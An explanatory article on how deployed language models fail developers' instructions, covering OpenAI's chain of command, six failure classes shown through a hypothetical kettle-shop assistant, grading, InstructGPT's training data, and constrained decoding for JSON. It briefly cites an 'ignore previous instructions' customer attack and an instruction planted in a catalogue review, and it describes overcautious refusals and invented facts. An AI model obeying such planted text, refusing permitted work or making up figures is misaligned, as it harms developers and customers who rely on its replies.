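# How deployed language models fail to follow instructions, and how those failures are classed and tested

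## What it means for a model to fail an instruction

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Many companies now build these models into their own products to answer customers, fill in forms and pass data to other software, and they usually give the model a list of rules. Instruction following is the model's ability to do what those rules require, such as answering in a given format or avoiding a subject. An instruction-following failure is a reply or action that breaks at least one requirement, whether or not the rest of it is correct. Replies that fail in this way are often otherwise polite and accurate, but they can still crash a program or mislead a customer.

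### Who gives the instructions

Three parties help determine how a deployed model behaves: the lab that trains it, the developer who builds a product on it, and the user who types into that product.

A lab first trains a new model to predict text from an enormous body of writing. At that stage, the model will continue any text, in any voice. Post-training then teaches it to behave as an assistant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines the input to a model as a conversation, meaning a list of messages, in which the model plays only one participant.

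A developer is a person or company that builds a product on a model through its application programming interface (API), the channel by which one program sends text to the model and gets text back. The developer writes a system prompt: the standing instructions that the model receives before any user has typed a word. Users often don't know it exists. (OpenAI's own vocabulary differs here. It keeps the word "system" for messages that OpenAI itself adds, and the developer's standing text goes into a "developer" message.)

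OpenAI, developers and users can give a model conflicting instructions, so OpenAI's Model Spec ranks them in a chain of command. OpenAI's root rules, most of them prohibitions, come first, and no developer or user can override them. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Last are default guidelines, which developers and users can override without saying so. Text that a tool returns, such as a page from a product catalogue, carries no authority by itself. If a customer review in the catalogue contains the words "give this buyer a refund", the model should treat them as data, not as an instruction. OpenAI replaced the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 but kept the ranking. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and called the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

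Whether ignoring an instruction counts as a failure depends on the rank of whoever gave it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer tells a car-sales assistant to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for a dollar. If the model declines, it has not failed, because the developer outranks the customer.

### A support assistant with six rules

A hypothetical online shop sells kitchen appliances and uses a model to answer customers. The model's system prompt contains six constraints, each a single requirement that a reply can meet or break. OpenAI drew six classes from developers' feedback and published them in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* in April 2025. The prompt has one constraint for each class, and OpenAI's name for the class follows each constraint.

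1. Reply with a single JSON object that has two fields, "message" and "products", and write nothing outside it. (Format following)
2. Do not tell the customer to contact support. (Negative instructions)
3. To start a return, first ask for the order number; ask for the email address only once you have it. (Ordered instructions)
4. In any reply about a return, state that the customer has 30 days from delivery to send the item back. (Content requirements)
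5. List products from the lowest price to the highest. (Ranking)
6. If the catalogue does not contain a fact the customer asks for, write "I don't have that information". (Overconfidence)

JSON is a plain-text format for labelled data that programs can read. The shop's website reads the JSON object, shows the message in the chat window and displays a picture card for each product.

A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked. She wants to return it, and she asks what else the shop has under £50 and whether the cheapest one will run off the 1,000-watt socket in her caravan. The catalogue lists three kettles, at £24, £32 and £45, with their colours and capacities but no wattages. In a reply that meets all six rules, the message apologises for the kettle, asks for the order number, mentions the 30 days and, on the caravan, contains the sentence "I don't have that information". The product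 list gives the kettles at £24, £32 and £45, in that order. The cases below each change one thing in this reply.

Suppose the model writes "So sorry to hear that! Here's what I found:" and then gives the correct JSON object. A person would find this polite, but the website's code requires the first character to be an opening brace, so it cannot read the reply and shows the customer an error. OpenAI writes in the *Model Spec* that output used by an application typically has to follow a precise format.

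In another failure, the object is intact, but the message ends with "If you need anything else, please contact our support team." The customer takes this stock courtesy literally and joins the telephone queue that the shop installed the assistant to shorten.

When the model breaks the order rule, the damage comes a step later. The model asks the customer for her email address "so that I can find your order", which sounds sensible, but the software treats whatever she types next as an order number, searches for it, and reports that no such order exists.

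Leaving out the 30-day deadline is harder to notice than any of these, because every sentence in the reply is true and a customer who has never seen the system prompt can't tell that anything is missing. If she posts the kettle back in the sixth week, the shop will refuse it.

A wrong ranking can be just as hard to notice. The reply lists the kettles at £32, £24 and £45 instead of cheapest first, though each price is correct. The website puts a "cheapest" badge on the first card, so a shopper buys the £32 kettle and pays £8 more than she needed to.

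The last reply seems the most helpful: "Yes, the £24 kettle draws 900 watts, so your caravan socket will cope." But the model made up that figure, and the kettle actually draws 2,200 watts and trips the supply. OpenAI calls this class of failure overconfidence, though "missing-data failure" is more exact. The model answers or acts as if it had information that is missing, despite an instruction to say so or to ask.

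*TOD-ProcBench* (2025), a test based on task-oriented dialogues, creates noncompliant replies from compliant ones written by people. A language model alters the relevant instruction, then revises the reply as little as possible to fit the altered version, so that the reply breaks the original instruction. The revised reply is still fluent, so no one can identify it as noncompliant by its tone.

Real system prompts are longer and more restrictive than the shop's. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) prints several from Yellow.ai, a company that sells support assistants to businesses. One, for an IT helpdesk, limits replies to four sentences and 100 words but also requires an empathetic acknowledgement, a direct answer, a link where one applies and a thoughtful follow-up question, which leaves about one sentence for each part. The same prompt supplies one fixed sentence for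 requests outside the assistant's scope and another for questions it cannot answer. A different prompt forbids the model to recommend contacting support, with the reason "You are the support."

A model can break a rule that it can recite. Predicting the next word doesn't force the text to agree with a rule stated earlier, because the rule is one influence among many and habits learned from other text can outweigh it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found this in one small open model, which already tended towards the forbidden word before it was told not to use it. Forgetting is a poor explanation, since Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, observed models restating a research brief's constraints correctly while their proposals departed from them, though the mechanism is still an open question.

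### What does not count as failing an instruction

A model may list the kettles in the wrong order because it cannot correctly compare two prices. The list technically breaks the ranking rule, and the customer loses the same £8, but the error is in arithmetic, so rewording the rule will not fix it. A developer can check for this by giving the model only the three prices and asking it to sort them in ascending order. If it sorts them correctly there but wrongly under the full system prompt, it can compare prices and is failing to follow the instruction.

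A reply can also be factually wrong without breaking any rule. If the model gives a kettle's capacity as 1.7 litres where the catalogue has 1.5, the answer is wrong but breaks none of the shop's six rules. Tripathi and colleagues therefore mark each reply separately for instruction-following and correctness, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other. They list the instructions the reply violated, and they record whether the model answered correctly, added something the source material did not support, or abstained.

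The caravan question is a borderline case. The model has no wattage figure, which is not a fault. It fails the instruction by writing "900 watts", because the developer had supplied the sentence to use when a figure is missing.

When a model cannot follow an instruction, OpenAI wants it to say so and then follow the remaining instructions. An automatic check may still mark that honest reply as a violation. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a lipogram, a text that must avoid a given letter, and sorts the replies that its program rejected. Some used the letter in the lipogram itself. In others, the model explained that the task was infeasible or merely restated the rule, and used the letter in doing so. Someone has to read the rejected replies to tell these cases apart.

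A model can refuse a request on safety grounds without failing an instruction. Suppose the shop's system prompt also said "answer every question about cleaning products in full", and a customer asked how to make a poisonous gas from descaler and bleach. A model that declines goes against the developer's instruction to obey a higher-ranked rule, so under OpenAI's ranking the developer's instruction did not apply. But if a model refuses to recommend any descaler at all out of misplaced caution, no higher rule justifies the refusal, and the developer can fairly call it a failure.

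Some instructions have more than one reasonable reading. The shop's ranking rule seems clear until delivery charges are considered. If the £24 kettle costs £9 to deliver and the £32 one ships free, their order depends on whether "price" includes delivery, and a model that picks either reading has not failed the instruction. Other instructions are unclear from the start, such as "write with a funny tone", an example from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). When intent is unclear, OpenAI advises models to give a robust answer or a safe guess, state their assumptions, and ask for clarification where that makes sense. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* went further, stating that models should "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and use judgement in situations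 the instructions don't cover. That may help with delivery charges, but it should not change how a model handles the JSON object, which requires no interpretation.

Developers also write prompts that contradict themselves, sometimes without noticing. OpenAI's example of a negative instruction is "Don't ask the user to contact support", and its example for overconfidence is an instruction to provide the support contact email when the model does not know the answer. Each is reasonable alone, but if a developer put both in one system prompt, it would be hard to say which reply was right when the model did not know the answer.

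### Evals, graders and two ways of counting

An eval is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for marking the replies. The shop's developer might collect 200 customer messages, run them through the model before each change to the system prompt, and mark the replies. The grader is whoever or whatever does the marking, which can be a person, a program or another language model.

Zhou and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each way of grading responses. Human graders are slow and expensive, and two of them may disagree. A model used as a grader is only as reliable as its judgement. A program is cheap to run and gives the same result every time, but it can check only what they call "verifiable" instructions, those that a simple test can settle. In the shop's prompt, a few lines of code can confirm that the JSON parses and that the prices are in ascending order. The ban on sending customers to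 support is harder to check. A search for the words "contact support" will miss "our team on the phone will sort this out" and will wrongly flag "there is no need to contact support".

The grader also has to determine which constraints apply. If a customer only asks whether the shop sells toasters, the 30-day deadline is irrelevant, and a reply that omits it breaks no rule. Tripathi and colleagues prompted their model grader to first identify every rule, then set aside those that do not apply to the query, and only then list violations, with a reason for each.

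A model can be scored by constraint, which gives the share of all constraints that its replies met, or by whole prompt, which gives the share of prompts for which the reply met every constraint. All six rules apply to the message about the cracked kettle, so a reply that breaks only the ranking rule scores five out of six (83%) by constraint and zero by whole prompt.

The share of constraints a model meets does not determine the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint. Suppose every prompt has six constraints and the model meets 83% of them overall. The whole-prompt score is zero if each reply breaks exactly one constraint, but 83% if one reply in six breaks all of them and the rest break none. If failures are independent, the whole-prompt score is the single-constraint rate raised to the power of the number of constraints. A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time would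 then meet all six in about 74% of replies (0.95⁶), and all twelve in about 54% if each prompt had twelve.

Researchers commonly report accuracy on both single constraints and whole prompts, but the labels are easy to confuse. Zhou and colleagues use "instruction-level" accuracy for single constraints, whereas *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses "ins" for the whole-prompt score.

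For the shop's developer, the whole-prompt figure is closer to what customers experience, since one fault is enough to blank the chat window. The count by constraint is more useful for deciding which rule to rewrite. Both measures count a misplaced price and an invented wattage equally, though the wattage error would matter more to a customer with a caravan. Repeated trials are needed to find out whether the same message would get an acceptable reply the next time, because neither measure can show this from a single run.

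## How customers' prompts and complaints reached the labs, 2022 to 2024

The lab that trained the model would not see most of the failures in the shop's chat window. To train against them, a lab needs developers' prompts and someone to judge the replies. OpenAI gathered both for InstructGPT, a family of models it made the default in its API in January 2022.

### Customers' prompts as training data

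GPT-3, the model OpenAI had offered until then, often continued a request instead of carrying it out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt in French that asks for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 answered with three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

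Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI had few to train on. It hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, to write the first prompts. They made up some of these and based others on the uses that companies had described when applying for API access. A separate labeller first made those descriptions vague enough to hide the applicant. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company released an early InstructGPT model in January 2021 and then collected the prompts customers typed to it in the Playground, a web page where developers try out models.

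Each time customers switched to an InstructGPT model, a pop-up told them that OpenAI could train on their prompts. The researchers took prompts from the Playground and left out traffic from finished products, because consent was easier to get in the Playground. They removed near-duplicates by checking for long shared openings, and kept at most about 200 prompts per organisation.

Training had three steps. Labellers first wrote model answers to nearly 13,000 prompts, of which only 1,430 came from customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, 80% of them from customers, labellers ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. Ranking K replies gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. OpenAI used these to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a numerical score. For a prompt x, a preferred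 reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, the training reduces the quantity

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the score and σ is a function that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The quantity is close to zero when the preferred reply scores far higher, and it grows when the scores are in the wrong order. In the last step, OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts, adjusting the model towards replies that the reward model scored highly.

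A ranking records which reply a labeller liked better, but not why. If a prompt sets a limit of 100 words, a fluent answer of 120 words may still rank above a clumsy one of 95, and the reward model then learns to give only a small penalty for breaking the limit.

Customers' prompts were reaching OpenAI by 2022, but the complaints about the replies came from contracted labellers rather than customers. The labellers had to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted, without seeing the product it was for. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI usually had only one of them judge each comparison.

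### Eleven yes-or-no flags

To find out what was wrong with a reply, OpenAI had labellers give it a mark from 1 to 7 and answer eleven yes-or-no questions. Four of these flags matter most to developers:

- whether the reply failed to follow the correct instruction or task;
- whether it satisfied a constraint stated in the prompt, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less";
- whether it made up facts in a closed-domain task, meaning one where the reply should use only the supplied text, such as a summary;
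- whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

The other seven covered matters such as violent content, harmful advice and moral judgements, and labellers set them too rarely to separate the models.

InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on all four flags. Labellers found made-up facts in 41% of GPT-3's closed-domain replies and 21% of InstructGPT's. Ouyang and colleagues chart the results for the other three flags. The scale for explicit constraints stops at 50%, so even the best model apparently satisfied them in no more than about half of its replies. If that share also counts replies to prompts that set no constraint, it understates how often the models followed constraints.

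In its January 2022 post, OpenAI gave a slightly lower rate of made-up facts for InstructGPT, 17%. The rate was 8% for a version trained only on the labellers' written answers, although labellers preferred the fully trained model. Length may be part of the reason for the gap, because the written answers averaged 38 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and short answers have less room for made-up facts.

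The flags are a coarse early classification of failures. The single flag for explicit constraints covers five of the six classes that OpenAI published in 2025: format, prohibitions, order, required content and ranking. A labeller would have marked the shop's greeting in front of the JSON, its advice to contact support and its badly sorted kettles the same way. About 26% of the prompts in the ranking data contained an explicit constraint other than a safety one, which is a large share for one flag to cover. The flag for made-up facts is close to the sixth class, overconfidence, but it applies even if the developer hasn't told the model what to do when information is missing.

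Some failures had no flag. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT treated the premise as true and offered several theories. It also hedged too much on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because they had told labellers to reward replies that expressed uncertainty. They also noticed that the model did worse when a prompt combined several explicit constraints, as in "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France", or asked for a summary in a set number of sentences.

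### OpenAI Evals and the call for failing tests

In March 2023, OpenAI released Evals, free software for testing models, alongside GPT-4 and invited outsiders to contribute tests. TechBriefly quoted the company as hoping these would represent "a maximally wide set of failure modes and difficult tasks". OpenAI wanted to use the tests to find shortcomings and catch regressions, where a new model fails at something its predecessor could do. It supplied ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 struggled with as a sample. Contributors were unpaid, but OpenAI promised GPT-4 access to those who submitted high-quality tests.

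A complaint written as an eval is much easier to act on. If the shop's developer writes only that the model "keeps getting the price order wrong", an engineer at OpenAI has to guess at the prompt and the catalogue. With an eval, the engineer can reproduce the failure and check the next model for it. But writing an eval takes effort, and the developer must say in advance what counts as a correct reply. Developers are therefore more likely to report failures this way when there is a clear right answer, as with a wrong label, than when the problem is a missing courtesy or a misleading tone.

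OpenAI later ran a hosted version on its developer platform. OpenAI's *Working with evals* gives the example of a model told to sort IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" or "Other" and to "Respond with only one of those words". The developer uploads tickets with the correct labels, and a grader checks whether each reply matches its label exactly. For a ticket about a monitor that won't turn on, "Hardware" passes. The grader fails both "This is a Hardware issue", which breaks the format, and "Software", which is the wrong category.

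OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would retire the hosted platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 31 October as the date existing evals become read-only and 30 November as the shutdown date. OpenAI told developers to move to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

### What developers can share in 2026

By default, OpenAI does not use data from its API to improve its models. An organisation's owner can opt in, for all projects or only some, through the three channels described in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. In the table below, fine-tuning means further training a model on the developer's own examples.

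| Channel | What OpenAI receives | What the developer gets | Who cannot take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down reports | A Playground conversation up to that point, with any uploaded files | No payment | Customers with zero data retention |
| Evals and fine-tuning data | Tests and training examples from the chosen projects | Up to 7 free eval runs a week; cheaper use of models made by reinforcement fine-tuning | Customers with zero data retention and certain others |
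| Inputs and outputs | Prompts and replies from the chosen projects | Free daily tokens, if eligible | Enterprise customers, customers with zero data retention and certain others |

Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's replies. The closure of the hosted platform presumably removes most of the eval half of the second channel.

OpenAI introduced the free tokens in December 2024. The offer was due to end on 30 April 2025, but OpenAI extended it in *Good News! Extended* and promised 30 days' notice before stopping. Eligible organisations in the higher usage tiers, which OpenAI assigns largely by past spending, get up to 1 million tokens a day across a group of larger models and up to 10 million across a group of smaller ones. For the two lowest tiers, the limits are 250,000 and 2.5 million. OpenAI bills in full any request that would take the day's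 total over the limit, so a developer with a limit of 1 million who has used 975,000 tokens and sends a request of 30,000 pays for all 30,000. The list of eligible models ends at GPT-5.6 and includes none of the GPT-6 models that OpenAI now sells. If the list is up to date, the offer encourages developers to share the failures of older models.

OpenAI says it will use the shared data to identify usage patterns, measure model quality and inform future evaluation and training. No one outside the company knows how much of it goes into a given model. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index by Stanford's CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, gave OpenAI zero for disclosing which products' usage data it trains on and zero for disclosing how it notifies the affected users.

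Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 barred the company from training on content that API customers sent it. Google's Gemini API terms that year allowed it to use prompts and replies from the free service to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them, but Google did not use those from the paid service for this purpose. OpenAI, by contrast, offers paying developers free tokens if they share their data.

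### Which failures the sample misses

For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted API customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which tilted the group supplying prompts towards people those employees knew. About 96% of the data was in English. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57% of the prompts in the ranking data, while extracting information from a text, the kind of task whose output goes to other software, made up 1.9%. Half of the prompts were at most 64 tokens long, far shorter than a typical system prompt.

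The duplicate filter probably skewed the sample further. Every request from the shop's assistant would open with the same six rules, so a filter that matches long shared openings would treat a day's traffic as one repeated prompt. This is a reasonable way to collect varied tasks, but it removes the evidence that a model obeys a rule in the morning and breaks it in the afternoon.

There is no public count of who opts in to the 2026 channels, so the direction of the bias has to be inferred from their terms. A million free tokens a day could cover most of a small shop's bill. A company that sends a billion tokens a day would get only 0.1% of its usage free, which would barely cover the legal review of the sharing agreement. Hobby projects, prototypes and young companies are therefore likely to be over-represented among those that share traffic for the tokens.

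Enterprise customers cannot share their traffic, and customers with zero data retention cannot use any of the channels. OpenAI also asks those who do share to leave out sensitive, confidential and proprietary information, and to confirm that they have permission to share the data. A bank or a hospital could hardly meet those conditions with real cases, and even the kettle shop would struggle, because its customers type in order numbers and email addresses. So OpenAI will see few failures that depend on long internal rulebooks or private records. It also gives no free tokens for tool use, such as having the model look up an order, so developers have less reason to share work in which the model takes actions.

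Another weakness of thumbs-down reports is that someone has to notice the failure. Suppose the shop's assistant puts text outside the JSON in 1% of replies and leaves out the 30-day deadline in another 1%. If a tester notices nine in ten of the broken formats but one in twenty of the omissions, and reports everything noticed, OpenAI receives 18 reports about format for each report about the deadline, even though the two failures are equally common. Testers would under-report wrong price orders and invented wattages in the same way. And because the thumbs-down button is in the Playground, a format error that crashes the live website produces no report unless the developer reproduces it in the Playground.

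Shared traffic avoids part of this problem because it includes failures that nobody noticed. Those failures aren't marked, so OpenAI still needs a grader to find them. The traffic also doesn't show what happened after the model's reply. A grader can see that the model asked for an email address before an order number, but not that the shop's software then searched for an order that did not exist.

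None of the channels captures developers who gave up. A company that could not get a model to keep items in price order may have moved the sorting into its own code, switched to another lab or dropped the feature, so its later traffic contains no ranking failures. Interviews can recover some of these cases if the lab also talks to developers who left.

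## Broken output formats and how they were repaired, from 2023

When another program reads a model's reply, one stray sentence or misnamed field can stop that program, as the greeting before the JSON did on the shop's website. Software can detect such failures without human judgement, so format was the first class that developers and labs addressed with engineering rather than with better wording or more training. Software can check word limits just as easily, but a 105-word message doesn't crash a website when the limit is 100.

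### One schema and three failing replies

Developers describe the format they need in a JSON Schema, a file that lists the fields an object must have and the type of value each one holds. A schema for the shop's assistant might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "message": {"type": "string"},
    "products": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
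        "properties": {
          "name": {"type": "string"},
          "price": {"type": "number"},
          "watts": {"type": ["number", "null"]}
        },
        "required": ["name", "price", "watts"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["message", "products"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "required" lines make every field compulsory, and the "additionalProperties" lines forbid any others. The catalogue has no wattages, so the wattage can be either a number or null, which means "no value" in JSON.

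Suppose a customer asks for the cheapest kettle. The model might write:

```
Here you go! {"message": "This is our cheapest kettle.", "products": [{"name": "Basic kettle", "price": 24, "watts": null}]}
```

The website's parser, the code that turns JSON text into data, stops at the letter H. Or the model might leave out the greeting but rename a field:

```
{"message": "This is our cheapest kettle.", "items": [{"name": "Basic kettle", "price": 24, "watts": null}]}
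```

This parses, but the website looks for "products", finds nothing and shows no picture card. Comparing the reply with the schema would catch the error. No such check catches the next one:

```
{"message": "This is our cheapest kettle.", "products": [{"name": "Basic kettle", "price": 24, "watts": 900}]}
```

Every field is present and 900 is a number, so the reply satisfies the schema. Someone would have to check the catalogue to find out that the model made the figure up.

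### Retries, parsers and JSON mode

The earliest repairs handled the model's output without changing the model. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes developers relying on careful prompts, open-source tools and repeated requests. A retry loop parses the reply and, if parsing fails, asks the model again. If 5% of replies fail and each attempt is independent, one retry cuts the failure rate to 0.25%. But at a failure rate of 60%, four retries still leave about 8% of requests without a readable reply, and retries don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

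Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked several models to answer school maths problems in JSON. Claude 3 Haiku's replies failed to parse 60% of the time, Llama 3 8B's 23% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.1%. Claude 3 Haiku had no parsing failures on the same problems in YAML, another data format, but 87% of its replies failed to parse when it had to give medical diagnoses in YAML. Developers therefore had to retest the parser whenever they changed the model, the format or the task. When Tam and colleagues used a second prompt to have Claude 3 Haiku reformat any output that would not parse, scores in JSON and YAML improved.

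OpenAI introduced JSON mode at its 2023 developer conference. When a developer turns it on, the model returns valid JSON far more reliably, but the JSON may not fit the developer's schema. A reply with "items" in place of "products" would still be valid JSON. Willison wrote in *OpenAI*, a blog note on the product that followed, that the JSON usually came back intact but something could always go wrong. People running open models already had stricter tools, such as jsonformer and the grammars in llama.cpp, which controlled the model's choice of each token.

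### Structured Outputs and constrained decoding

OpenAI added that stricter method to its API on 6 August 2024 as Structured Outputs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI responds to ‘very popular demand’* (2024) called it developers' top-requested feature. A developer can attach a schema to the model's reply or to a function call, in which the model supplies inputs to the developer's own software.

OpenAI reported that, on its own eval of complex schemas, the older gpt-4-0613 matched the schema less than 40% of the time. The new gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93% without constrained decoding and 100% with it. The two models differ in much besides schema training, so the rise to 93% can't all be credited to that training. The last seven points are easier to attribute to constrained decoding. They matter to developers because, at 93%, a shop handling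 1,000 messages a day would show errors to about 70 customers.

Constrained decoding works as follows:

1. Before the model writes anything, the software converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that determine which strings are legal. One rule might read: an object is an opening brace, then its fields, then a closing brace.
2. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as it always does.
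3. The software works out which tokens the grammar permits after the text so far, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Engineers call this masking.
4. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, picks a token, and returns to step 2.

If p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all the permitted tokens, then the masked probability is

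q(t) = p(t) / Z if the grammar permits t, and q(t) = 0 otherwise.

At the start of the shop's reply, the grammar permits an opening brace but not the word "Here", so the model cannot produce the friendly greeting, however probable it was. The permitted tokens change as the reply grows. For example, once the model has written `{"mess`, the grammar does not permit a second opening brace.

Masking does not prevent errors like the invented wattage. Suppose the model has reached the "watts" field and gives 900 a probability of 0.50, all other numbers together 0.20, null 0.25 and the bare word `unknown` 0.05, treating each as one token for simplicity. The schema rules out only the bare word, so Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, is 0.95, and the probability of 900 rises slightly, to 0.53. If the developer had forgotten to allow null, Z would be 0.70 and the model would write 900 about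 71% of the time. A schema that allows only numbers forces the model to write one even if the catalogue doesn't contain it. OpenAI's sample schema for extracting tasks from meeting notes allows null for a missing due date or owner.

Some other tools use finite-state machines instead of context-free grammars. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot track an unlimited number of open brackets. It works for simple schemas but poorly for recursive ones, such as a web page whose sections can contain other sections. OpenAI's grammars handle these, but they delay the first request with a new schema, usually by less than ten seconds and sometimes by up to a minute.

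The guarantee had exceptions at launch. A reply that hit its length limit stopped partway through the object. A model that refused an unsafe request returned the refusal in a separate field, which the developer's code had to check. When a model made several function calls at once, the calls might not match their schemas. OpenAI also warned that the values inside a valid object could still be wrong, such as a mistaken step in an equation.

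### The dispute over format and reasoning

In the month OpenAI launched Structured Outputs, Tam and colleagues argued that strict formats make models reason worse. On the school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in ordinary text and 75% in JSON with no set schema, but 49% when the prompt specified a schema. Almost all of that model's JSON parsed, so unreadable replies could not explain the drop. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B also lost accuracy with a schema in the prompt, while Gemini 1.5 Flash barely changed.

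Part of the cause was the order of the fields. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. Because a model generates text from left to right, it produced the answer before any reasoning. Developers can avoid this by putting the reasoning field first and enforcing that order. When Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, it scored 92% on the maths problems with Structured Outputs and 95% in free text, while on the letter task it scored 86% with Structured Outputs and 83% in free text. Formats sometimes helped with classification too. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was markedly better at choosing among 49 diseases in JSON mode.

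The company dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software, objected in 2024 that the comparison was unfair. The objection is reasonable because a request for JSON changes the prompt and usually the shape of the answer, whereas masking changes only which tokens the model can choose. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects by running the same format-requesting prompt with and without a mask. The six open models they tested averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a mask enforced it. The request therefore lowered the average by about four points, and the mask lowered it by less than two more, even though it raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%.

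Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that under certain conditions masking can't make the correct answer less likely. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Masking divides each allowed token's probability by the total probability of all the tokens allowed at that step. That total is never greater than 1, so the correct answer's probability can't fall if the grammar allows that answer. In their experiments on eleven open models, masking matched or beat free generation when the prompt asked for the expected format. The larger gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules about the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters in the letter task.

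The proof assumes that the model has already done the same reasoning in both cases, so it does not cover a mask applied while the model is still working out the answer. The proof also counts a correct answer in an unreadable format as wrong, whereas Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from replies that would not parse. Their scoring is the better test of whether reasoning suffers, while Nguyen and colleagues' scoring is closer to what a shop experiences when its website can't read the reply.

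Recent measurements disagree about the mask's effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) found that asking for JSON had little effect, ranging from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4, but that enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports an even larger drop for Hermes-4-405B, from 92.5% correct on the first attempt to 35%, although the model reached 100% after rounds of repair. In the same test, masking raised a weak model from 0% to 75%. A general figure for the effect of masking would be little use to a developer, who has to test the particular model with the mask on and off.

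The size of the schema also matters. Lee and colleagues found no loss in Claude Haiku 4.5 with schemas that had little more than a field for reasoning and a field for the answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave the same model a much larger schema, with fields for its understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of each step. On hard competition maths, Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Asking for the same content in prose gave 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explained only part of the fall. Fan attributes most of it to replies that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The limit doesn't fully explain the fall in GPT-4o mini, which still lost 28 points when the limit was four times as high.

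Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled Fan's heavy schema without measurable loss, while the more powerful Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder competition. The drop amounts to seven problems out of 133, too few to support a firm conclusion. Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning only when the task is already near the limit of a model's ability. The worst result came from forcing GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call. The model filled in the function's inputs without any visible working and scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text.

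There is more agreement about the remedy, which is to let the model reason first and format the result afterwards. Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second request. This used roughly twice as many tokens as doing both at once, but it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted reply improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11. Neither method may be worthwhile for the shop's assistant, which mostly copies names and prices from a catalogue.

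### What still breaks

Without constrained decoding, some models fail at formats much simpler than the shop's schema. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 open models multiple-choice questions with an instruction such as "Respond with only the letter." They varied only the labels on the four options. Average accuracy was 63% with the numbers 1 to 4, 42% with the letters A to D and 33% with Roman numerals.

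Changing the labels made the models less likely to answer in the required format, without reducing their knowledge. On a harder version of the test, 99% of replies used a permitted label when the labels were numbers, but only 51% did with letters and 44% with Roman numerals. Many models wrote a number when told to write a letter, and adding three worked examples to the prompt made no statistically significant difference. Lim and Lim also deleted the text of the options, so that guessing any permitted label would score 25%. The models scored 23% with numbers but only about 14% with letters.

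These were older open models, compressed to run on one graphics card, and the marking required an exact match, so "B." would fail where "B" passed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the models that OpenAI or Anthropic sell, but it shows that a model can choose the right answer and still be marked wrong because of how it labels that answer. A mask that permits only A, B, C and D would guarantee a valid label, but if the model was about to write "2" for the second option, the most probable of the four letters might not be B.

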